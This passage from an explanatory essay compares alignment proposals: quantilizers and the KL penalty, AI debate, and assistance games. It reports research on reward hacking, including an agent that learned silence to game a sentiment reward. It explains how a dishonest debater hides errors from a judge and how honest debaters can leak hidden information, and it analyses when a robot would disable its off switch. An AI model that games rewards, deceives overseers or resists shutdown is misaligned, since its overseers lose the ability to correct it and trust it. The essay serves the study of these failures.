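| Reference | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% | 0.01 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0% | 99.999% | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| KL penalty, overrated answers score 10 | 76% | 23% | 0.7% | 69 |
| KL penalty, overrated answers score 20 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 99.3% | 9,935 |

The quantilizer uses only the ranking, so it behaves the same whether the mistaken score is 10 or 20. The KL solution uses the size of the score, so a large enough mistake outweighs the penalty. A designer could instead cap the divergence at 2.3 nats, the same as the quantilizer's. That would still allow a policy that gives overrated answers about 20% of the time, for an expected harm of about 2,000.

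The quantilizer's stronger guarantee requires more sampling. To apply q = 0.1 to a language model, one can draw answers from the reference and keep about one in ten. Ziegler and colleagues, however, let their sentiment model move 10 nats from its starting point. A quantilizer at that distance has q = 1/22,026, so it would need to draw about 22,000 continuations for each one it used, and its harm bound would be about 22,000 times the harm of the reference. At the larger distances they tried, Ziegler and colleagues could not feasibly estimate even the ideal KL policy by sampling. Applying the KL penalty in training, by contrast, requires only the probabilities that the model and its frozen starting copy assign to each word fragment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the penalty per fragment as β times the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities.

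### Two lines of citation

The KL penalty came from control theory. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) traces it to KL control, a branch of the field in which an agent maximizes reward while staying close to a prior policy, and cites work by Todorov (2007) and by Kappen, Rawlik and their colleagues (2012). Jaques and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain and several universities, trained a network to predict the next note of a melody and kept a frozen copy. They then trained the network on rules of music theory while penalizing its distance from the copy. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as more pleasing. The team also applied the method to drug-like molecules.

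Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they followed Jaques's 2017 and 2019 papers in using the KL constraint, and they did not cite Taylor. Later work on RLHF, including *Aligning language models with human preferences*, cites Ziegler's paper for the procedure, so a reader who follows the citations back from there reaches control theory but not MIRI.

Several later papers used or cited Taylor's. Tom Everitt and colleagues used a quantilizing agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) and thanked Taylor for her comments. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems, also cites her paper. After Carey's experiments, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) restated the quantilizer's definition in closed form, so that it needs no arbitrary rule for ties. Since then researchers have mostly cited the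 quantilizer rather than developed it, so "dormant" is a fairer grade than "under study".

The two lines of work had people in common. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences with Jan Leike, was also a co-author of Everitt's paper, and Leike proofread it. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues thanked Leike for comments on their paper. At least one adviser to the OpenAI team had therefore read about quantilizers, so the missing citation does not show that nobody near the project had heard of them. The penalty still does not come from quantilizers, since KL control is eight years older than Taylor's paper and Ziegler and colleagues say where they got it.

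### Direct preference optimization

In 2023 a group at Stanford University used the KL solution to remove a whole stage from RLHF. Rearranging the formula for π* gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β × log(π*(y)/ρ(y)) + β × log Z.

Z is a sum over every possible answer to a prompt, which nobody can compute. But the comparison model from RLHF depends only on the difference between two rewards, and both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z and it cancels:

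r(y1) − r(y2) = β × [log(π*(y1)/ρ(y1)) − log(π*(y2)/ρ(y2))].

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out this step. Developers can now put the difference into the comparison model and adjust the language model until it predicts people's choices, without reinforcement learning. If training has doubled one answer's probability relative to the reference and halved the other's, the bracket is log 4, or 1.39. The model then predicts that people prefer the first answer 80% of the time with β = 1, but only 53% with β = 0.1. With a smaller β, the model must therefore move further from the reference to predict the same preference, as in RLHF.

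Direct preference optimization needs only a fixed set of comparisons and a training loop much like the ordinary supervised one, which a university or a small company can run. That made it easy for others to adopt, and researchers went on to publish refinements such as the 2025 paper on controlling the penalty's strength. The method came into use from a university, but this is weaker evidence against the importance of backing than it seems, because the method offered an easier way to reach an objective that OpenAI and others had already made standard. Developers already had the comparison data and reference models. A university method that required them to change the objective, as the quantilizer does, would have had a harder time.

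### What the penalty cannot prevent

The table above relies on one invented error in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.) The paper treats the learned reward as the true utility plus an error, and the result depends on whether that error is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

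Suppose that under the starting model the chance of an error above t is 1 in t cubed. For t = 1,000, that is one in a billion. A policy that raises the chance to 1% gains at least about 10 points of average reward at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. For t = 1,000,000, raising the chance to 1 in 100,000 gives the same gain at a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. By choosing ever rarer answers, a policy can collect as much reward as it likes with almost no KL divergence, while behaving like the starting model nearly all the time and being no more useful than it. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true utility, weakening the penalty makes the best policy as useful as one wants.

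Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts with two open reward models and searched for texts with extreme scores. The scores looked light-tailed. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from its base model but gain only 0.026 in reward. So the failure they proved possible does not seem to threaten these models. But their reassuring theorem assumes independent errors, which real reward models probably lack, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works.

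They note that a bounded reward prevents the failure. This follows from the KL solution, in which no answer can become more than exp(w/β) times as likely as under the reference if the rewards span a range w. When w is 2.3 times β, the factor is 10, the same as for the 0.1-quantilizer. But bounding a reward has drawbacks. A trading agent whose rewards stop at a fixed limit would have no reason to care about losses beyond it.

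Quantilizers don't escape the problem entirely. Kwa and colleagues also considered an agent that picks at random among all answers above a reward threshold, which is close to quantilizing. They showed that with heavy-tailed errors, this agent too ends up no more useful than the base model as the threshold rises, although its harm stays within the 1/q limit for any fixed q.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, questioned the reference policy instead of the reward. A language model's reference policy is a model that imitates people, not a trusted person. If the imitator is a careful Bayesian reasoner, it must allow for possibilities that its data cannot exclude, such as a person who behaves normally until some unprecedented event and then does something drastic. They proved that a policy that waits for such an event and then pursues nearly maximal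 reward can stay within a modest KL budget if the event and the reward are simple to describe. The bound does not depend on how much data the imitator has seen. More data helps only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complicated, which happens extremely slowly.

The theorem concerns an idealized reasoner that no computer can run, so Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent on top of the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher and earned reward for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. The agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing either. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, it used much of the budget early to settle into silence, after which staying silent used almost none. Another model compared transcripts and judged the original Mixtral the better teacher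 89% of the time. Even with a budget of 10 nats, a policy cannot guarantee an outcome that the reference produces less than once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that as many as one in 22,000 real teachers would go silent like this, and conclude that the imitator assigns too much probability to simple behaviour. They ran only seven experiments and discarded one as insufficiently trained, and they acknowledge that today's systems are too weak to show the full failure.

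This criticism also applies to quantilizers, although Cohen and colleagues mention them only as a closely related approach. In the proof, the imitator gives a small share of its probability to the bad policy, so a quantilizer whose q is smaller than that share could draw all its actions from that policy. Taylor's guarantee is only as good as the reference distribution, and *Embedded Agency* had already asked where trusted distributions come from.

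Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute it efficiently. Cohen and colleagues would tighten the constraint in uncertain situations, whereas work on capabilities has moved toward loosening it. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes weakening the penalty wherever the starting model is unsure, so that the trained model explores more. This method beat the standard penalty on addition problems.

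### Rediscovery or trainability

Control theorists and Taylor both arrived at the idea of rewarding an agent while tying it to trusted behaviour. Carey reports that Mishra and colleagues rediscovered quantilization itself in 2017, as a way to plan with a learned model of the world. Jaques and colleagues gave the same reason for caution as Taylor, writing that hand-made rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". People who work on imperfect rewards keep arriving at this idea, which suggests that it has merit. But that supports both formalisms equally, so it cannot explain why only one of them is in use.

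Alternatively, the KL penalty may have survived because laboratories could train with it. The penalty is a sum of small terms, one per word fragment, and developers can adjust β until the model is useful, while a quantilizer at the same distance from the reference discards nearly everything it samples. In a comment exchange on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, a contributor to its work on risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer was an open problem. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind cites Taylor for the idea of optimizing less strongly but expects the loss of performance to make it not worthwhile. This reason for rejecting the idea is hard to attribute to MIRI's lack of prestige.

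Weak quantilizers are practical to build, however. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, points out that conditioning a generative model can produce one, and Carey's method of imitating only the best demonstrations resembles the way OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on highly rated outputs. An even simpler method is to draw ten answers from the reference distribution and keep the one with the highest reward. An answer must be among the ten draws to be chosen, so its probability is at most ten times what it is under the reference. This gives the same tenfold limit on expected harm as a 0.1-quantilizer, but takes about ten times the compute of a single answer.

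Ease of training explains most of the KL penalty's success, and it counts as merit here because the number of operations does. Backing better explains why the quantilizer's one clear advantage, its limit on every action, was tested less thoroughly. Carey's demonstrations for the hopping robot took about four hours to collect, while OpenAI tested the KL penalty on a 774-million-parameter model with up to 60,000 human comparisons per task. With comparable effort, researchers might have found out how much performance a per-action limit sacrifices in a language model.

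## Debate: one proposal under several sponsors

Debate, which three OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, has had one well-funded sponsor after another, because Geoffrey Irving, one of the three, kept working on it as he moved to Google DeepMind, the UK government and, in 2026, a new nonprofit. Taylor's quantilizer never had a large laboratory behind it. Debate owes its survival to Irving unless colleagues carried on the work at the places he left, in which case something else must have helped.

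### The proposal

RLHF, which OpenAI was developing at the same time, needs people who can tell which of two answers is better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to compare the answers directly. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum. The method relies on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that a system trained to win also learns to be honest. After training, the developer can use a system's answer without running a debate.

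In one example from "AI safety via debate", Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of objections until they reach a statement that a human judge can evaluate, without listing every argument for and against the two places.

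Irving and his co-authors justified the idea with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, can solve the problems in the class P on its own. With one adviser of unlimited ability, who proposes a solution for the judge to check, it can solve those in NP, such as sudoku, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. With two advisers who debate and always make the best possible move, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and complexity theorists generally believe it is much larger, although nobody has proved this.

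Counting prime numbers shows where the extra power comes from. There are six primes below 16, but Alice claims seven, and to defend the claim she has to split the range in half and give a count for each part. She correctly says that four primes lie below 8, so she must falsely claim three from 8 to 15, and Bob picks that half. She then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob picks the second group. However she divides those two, after two more splits she has to call 12, 14 or 15 prime, which the judge can refute unaided. The judge has only had to do a few small additions and test one number, and for a million numbers 20 splits are enough.

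The general proof takes two sentences, because a textbook theorem already describes every PSPACE problem as a game of alternating moves. The link between that theorem and the supervision of AI was new. The proposers call the complexity results "analogies only". The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge who never errs on the final small question. The proposers worried that people might make such errors, since people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

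### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so the one machine experiment in the proposal used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognize a digit from six nonzero pixels picked at random. On its own, it was right 59.4% of the time, or 48.2% with four pixels. In the debate, two players saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. After each named its digit, they took turns showing the judge one pixel at a time. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images with six pixels and on 85.2% with four.

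The judge had an easier task in the debate than before because it chose between two digits instead of ten, but the liar won an image if any of the nine possible lies worked. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance, and won whenever the judge guessed wrong, the honest player's share of wins fell to 74.4% and 59.7%. The players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge freely, so nobody had to train a debater. The result is good evidence that two opponents choose more informative pixels than chance does, though it is weak evidence about arguments, because a player could pick a misleading pixel but could not lie about what it showed.

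### OpenAI and the obfuscated argument

The next experiments used people in place of machines. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (February 2019) called for such experiments, and Irving hired Beth Barnes, previously research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist, to run them. In the second half of 2019 the main researchers were Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving, with a few paid contractors as debaters, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported in *Writeup* (2020). This was a small effort for OpenAI, whose language work went mostly into RLHF and larger models. In *What just happened?*, Ngo complains that the theory of such proposals was "immediately decoupled" from the engineering their authors then did. He also recalls that alignment researchers at the time talked far more about iterated amplification, Christiano's rival proposal, than about debate.

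Barnes's team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The debaters understood the answers and the judges did not. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. At first the team missed this target even when capable judges spent about an hour on a debate. The dishonest debater dodged questions, or claimed to have meant something else by an earlier statement.

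The team responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy does not know how the debate continued, so a liar has to settle every detail in advance or risk a contradiction. With human debaters the team could only approximate this, for instance by having them play in teams of two. In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are far too long for any judge to read.

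Irving moved to DeepMind around the end of 2019, and the work at OpenAI continued for about another year. It then ran into a problem that Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020) but could not fix. A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a large number that mathematicians know to be a product of primes nobody has identified. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and supports this by claiming that it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these supporting claims is false, but identifying which one would require much of the work of factoring the number.

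Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a real debate, since a judge could see that one task is much harder than the other. But they found people could build similar arguments for every physics question they had studied. The liar chooses a plausible supporting claim that would be true about half the time even if the main claim were false, builds on it, and repeats this until nobody knows which supports are false. In an argument of 1,000 steps with one error, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Complicated honest arguments look almost the same to the judge, because nearly every step in either kind is correct.

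This undercut the complexity result. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may use randomness. By that measure, two debaters are little better than a single adviser. They thought machine learning experiments or theory would be more useful than further experiments with people. Christiano left OpenAI within weeks. Barnes was still there in April 2021, when Filan (2021) interviewed her about debate for his podcast, but the next major theoretical paper came from DeepMind.

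### DeepMind's repair of the theorem

Irving led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, which also worked on language-model safety. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addressed two weaknesses in the 2018 theorem. The theorem required the honest debater to be able to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and it applied only to deterministic systems, whereas language models choose their words partly at random. Under the new protocols, the honest debater can always win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many.

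*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes one of these protocols. Alice claims that a long computation, some of whose steps are human judgements, will probably end in "yes". For each bit of the computation in turn, she states the probability that it is 1, and the two debaters jointly draw a random number to set it, so neither can rig the draw. Bob may stop her at any step he thinks is wrong, and the judge then checks only that step. If Bob never objects, the last bit is the verdict.

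When the disputed step is a human judgement, the judge has to collect many fresh judgements and compare their average with Alice's probability. The theorem is attractive because the number needed doesn't grow with the length of the computation. But if a small shift in people's answers changes the final result by no more than the same amount, the protocol's constants still require about 20 million judgements. Nobody could run this version as written, though a tighter proof could lower the number.

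The repair also left the problem of obfuscated arguments unsolved. It covers questions that the honest debater can answer by writing out a feasible series of checkable steps, but an expert or a model may know things from experience that no such series captures. In June 2024, four months after Irving moved again, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) discussed how to extend the model to this problem. DeepMind's debate research therefore did not depend on having Irving on staff.

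### Experiments with people and models as judges

By 2023 other groups had begun their own experiments. Anthropic set out its plans in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Sam Bowman, who led the work there, described them in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* as a fork of ideas that included the 2018 paper. Anthropic is not an independent judge of debate's merit, since its head, Dario Amodei, co-wrote that paper.

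Researchers at New York University hired half of the university's debate team. The debaters read a story that the judge could not see and argued about a question on it, using verified quotations. In comparison rounds, the judge heard only one adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Researchers call this set-up consultancy and use it as a stand-in for RLHF. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that judges did significantly better with debate, and that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The study covered only one kind of task.

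Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters in a similar reading task. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 60%, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety via Debate*. Weaker language models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) had weak models judge strong ones on a wider range of tasks, and debate again beat consultancy. Debate also clearly beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but the results were mixed on other tasks.

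That pattern matters because the 2018 proposal was about judges who lack ability, whereas hiding a text only deprives the judge of information. Irving and his co-authors had suggested this substitution themselves, since no AI system of the time knew more than people about most subjects. But a quotation can settle a dispute about a story in a turn or two, so these experiments hardly test the obfuscated argument, which needs a long chain of reasoning to hide an error. They support debate as a way to pass on evidence, but its use for difficult reasoning remains almost untested.

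Model size probably explains part of the delay. Christiano admitted in 2023 that he had misjudged what debate needed. He had expected it and related methods to start working "interestingly" with models the size of Curie, the second-largest in the GPT-3 series, but his estimate was too low by a factor of a hundred. By the usual estimates of Curie's size, even the largest GPT-3 was therefore several times too small. If so, no amount of funding for debate experiments in 2019 would have produced a working system unless it first paid for much larger models.

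Models have since grown larger, but the problem has shrunk less than Irving might have hoped. In August 2026 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that models can still sustain adversarial back-and-forth reasoning for only a couple of turns before their accuracy declines, whereas people can debate for hours. He expects more capable systems to overcome this. But a developer may have to train models specifically for long debates, in which case debate would need backing as well as better timing.

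### The UK government and the Alignment Project

In February 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, announced Irving as its research director, as UKTN reported in *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024). He told TIME that progress on alignment had been too slow and that he needed "to work on coordination instead", so debate was not his main reason for going. *Reflections on AISI*, his own account of the job, describes technical advice that was at first mostly about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Alignment later took up only about a fifth of that advice.

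The institute nevertheless became a centre of debate theory. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) combined Irving's two interests. The following month the institute published a protocol called prover-estimator debate. It was meant to counter a strategy that, as the institute describes it, lets a liar with little effort force an honest opponent to solve a much harder problem. A researcher who praised the mathematics thought the original title, with its promise to avoid obfuscation, was misleading, and noted that the authors did not present the result as settling whether obfuscated arguments defeat this kind of method. Irving agreed a year later that there was still no good solution.

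In 2026, Irving's group and DeepMind asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. In their paper, *Debate is efficient with your time*, Alice writes down the value of every gate in a logic circuit that computes the answer, and Bob points to one gate where she made an error. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the pointer takes 20 bits and the three values take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues prove that the judge can read similarly few bits for everything that efficient debates can decide. The debaters again have unlimited computing power, so the theorem does not apply to arguments whose errors neither side can find.

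The institute also raised money for other people's research. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Irving later wrote that the project had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, that about 100 were very promising, and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. In February 2026 the UK government put the fund at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. That works out at about £450,000 per project, with a maximum of £1 million. If Irving's count of promising applications was right, about 40 of them probably got nothing because of a lack of money rather than merit.

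The Alignment Project lists the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes among its funders, along with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. Amazon's contribution includes free cloud computing, as Tech.eu reported in *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The grants cover alignment in general, the control of systems that might be misaligned, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The research agenda includes formal fields such as information theory and game theory, as well as cognitive science, which bears on how well people judge arguments. Debate is one of many interests here, so the £27 million doesn't show how much backing debate itself has.

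Irving left the institute in 2026. He founded Sequent with colleagues from its Alignment Team and the research group Timaeus, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461*. Sequent soon changed its name to Resolution. It has announced a grant of $160 million, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Resolution plans theory and small- and medium-scale experiments, without large training runs, and its agenda is wider than debate. It is too early to tell how Irving's departure will affect debate research at the institute, though the government had already planned a second round of grants.

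### Why debate is still under study

| Year | Sponsor | Debaters | Result for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI | Unlimited power | Can decide PSPACE |
| 2019 | OpenAI | Unlimited power, with cross-examination | Can decide NEXP |
| 2020 | OpenAI | Polynomial time | Can trust only conclusions in MA |
| 2023 | DeepMind | Honest side polynomial, liar exponential | Checks one disputed step of a long computation |
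| 2026 | DeepMind, UK institute, two universities | Unlimited power | Reads a few bits of the transcript |

Irving worked on four of these five results, and he had raised the general worry behind the fifth years earlier. No other formalism so far in this comparison owes as much to one person. Yet the work continued at OpenAI for a year after he left and at DeepMind for at least two, and new people joined it. Mario Szegedy, a co-author in 2026, had shared the Gödel Prize for showing that a checker can verify a proof by reading a few bits of it. Holland and colleagues, who work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, show that a debater who wins honestly can still convey information about a separate matter by choosing which true statements to make. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their funding came through Australia's AI Safety Institute, which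 also backs the fund that Irving's team ran, so this group is also indirectly connected to him.

Institutional backing explains less of debate's survival. OpenAI assigned a handful of people to it and then moved on. Large sums came only in 2025 and 2026, at least seven years after the proposal. By then Irving had changed employers twice, and work on debate had continued. The laboratories paid him and his colleagues well to do theory, and a lone academic might have found it harder to get paid for that work in 2018. But the theorems needed no computing power, and university researchers have helped to prove the latest ones.

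The theorem explains better than institutional backing why people kept working on debate. It gave complexity theorists a problem stated in terms they already used, and each unrealistic assumption in one paper became the starting point of another. It probably would have attracted some of them without Irving, though more slowly, since few complexity theorists were reading about AI safety in 2018. Better models made the experiments of 2023 and 2024 possible, but theoretical work had continued without such models.

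As far as is known, none of this has led any laboratory to depend on debate to train its main models, though Irving describes the large developers' plans as including some form of AI-assisted supervision. Debates that collapse after a few turns are a problem of timing that better models may solve, but obfuscated arguments are a defect of the formalism itself. Money alone cannot fix this defect, since researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK institute have known about it since 2020 and none of them has solved it.

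## Assistance games: well funded in academia, little used in industry

Research on debate moved between laboratories, a government institute and a nonprofit. Work on the assistance game has been based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, where it had a famous advocate, a research centre and millions of dollars in funding. If any kind of backing were enough to bring a formalism into use, the assistance game should be in use by now.

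### A reward that only one player knows

Inverse reinforcement learning, a seemingly natural way to give machines human goals, infers a reward from a person's behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two problems with it. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn the goal of having coffee itself, when its goal should be for the person to have coffee. Second, the method assumes that the person works efficiently, as though alone, whereas someone who wanted to teach the robot would slow down, show it the spare supplies and let it try.

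They proposed what researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, and these parts:

- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set of possible values of θ, each describing something the human might want;
- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and θ;
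- a starting distribution over states and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

The reward parameter θ is drawn at random, and only the human sees it. At every step, the human and the robot both see the state, choose their actions and earn the same reward. The best solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. Teaching by the human and learning by the robot can raise that total, though the rules require neither.

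In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples would earn the human 1.02 points, but the robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 points, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

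The idea of a helper who doesn't know the goal predates the Berkeley work. Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, who had also worked on the 2012 method for learning from comparisons of short clips, published a similar model with two colleagues in 2014. Their model treated the person as part of the environment, whereas the Berkeley group made her a player, which gives her a reason to teach the helper.

### The off-switch game

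In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the same four researchers then used a tiny assistance game to study whether a robot would let a person turn it off. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, only she knows. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait for her to allow the action or press the switch.

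Suppose the robot's action is worth U to the human, where U is +2 or −1 with equal chance. Acting at once yields 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1), or 0.5 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring yields 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0, or 1.0, a gain of 0.5. In general, deferring yields the average of max(U, 0), which is never lower than the better of acting at once and switching off. The robot has an incentive to defer only because the human's decision carries information about U. If the switch instead shut the robot down at random half the time, waiting would yield 0.25 and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

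An earlier attempt by Nate Soares and colleagues, in 2015, could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off. The Berkeley result is stronger, but it depends on how often the human errs. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the stakes, deferring in the example yields 1 − 1.5e, which is less than 0.5 once e exceeds one in three. A more confident robot tolerates fewer errors:

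| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 5% |
| 99% | 1.97 | 1.98 | 0.5% |

A robot that is certain of an action's value U has no reason to defer to anyone who ever errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. They also study a human who errs more often when less is at stake. She allows the action with probability exp(U/β) / (exp(U/β) + 1), which is the comparison model from RLHF with switching off as the alternative, worth 0. Suppose β = 1 and the action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −1. She allows it 88% of the time when it is good and 27% of the time when it is bad, so deferring still yields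 about 0.75 on average.

The table also shows a problem for safety over time. As the robot learns what the human wants, it has less reason to defer to her, and will do so only if she is increasingly reliable. Designers can't fix this by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants, because that makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The game also doesn't cover a robot with other sources of information, which might disable the switch and learn more before deciding.

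Later papers continued to study imperfect humans. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) showed that a wrong model of the person can easily change how obedient a robot is and how much good it does, and advised designers to err on the side of obedience. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that with a boundedly rational human, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. These papers refine a useful insight, but a developer could not use any of them to train a system.

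### Money and prestige

The first paper appeared at Neural Information Processing Systems, a leading machine learning conference. One of its four authors, Stuart Russell, is a professor at Berkeley and co-wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. The authors had support from DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, among others.

In August 2016, two months after the first paper went online, Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Russell. It renewed the grant in January 2021, and Good Ventures lists the renewal at $11,955,246 over five years, a figure updated in 2024. Open Philanthropy also gave $200,000 to support the Center's students and postdocs and $500,000 to support its interns. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that works with the Center, received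 $705,000 from Open Philanthropy for research staff and other support, and another $1,126,160 for a computing cluster. These six grants total $20.0 million, and the foundation made others.

Open Philanthropy wanted the Center to help establish AI safety as an academic field, so its grants paid for people and a research community, and only part of the money can have gone to assistance games. The formalism also came before the grants, so the funding can explain why students at Berkeley kept working on the idea but not why it arose.

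Russell then took the idea to the general public in his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), the book argued that assistance games could be the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI. Pieter Abbeel, one of Russell's three co-authors on the off-switch paper, was at both OpenAI and Berkeley when he worked on it. OpenAI started its work on human comparisons, the rival approach, at about the same time, so at least one person there had worked on assistance games.

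### Planning over beliefs

A robot in an assistance game keeps a set of probabilities, called its belief, over the goals the human might have. Every human action shifts the belief, and the robot's own actions affect what the human does next, and so what the robot learns. To choose well, the robot has to plan across all the beliefs it might come to hold. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

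The number of possible beliefs grows quickly with the number of goals. If the robot rounds every probability to a multiple of 10%, it has 11 possible beliefs with two goals, 92,378 with ten and about 20 million with twenty. In principle it needs a plan for each belief in each state of the world.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game is easier than cooperative games in which both players have private information, because here only the human does, and it consists only of θ. But their reduction still requires a planner to choose, at every step, a full rule for what the human would do under each goal. With ten goals and five actions, there are 5 to the power 10 such rules, or about 9.8 million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need to search through these rules. Because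 the human knows everything, their planner can consider her best action for each goal separately. It must still plan over the robot's possible beliefs about the goal, however. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this intractable while a robot is running, and finds exact solutions only for problems in which one step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

RLHF avoids the difficulty and takes much less compute, because the model maximizes a single reward and does not keep track of the different goals the user might have. But it also loses the purpose of the assistance game, since training a model to produce single highly rated answers gives it little incentive to ask what the user meant.

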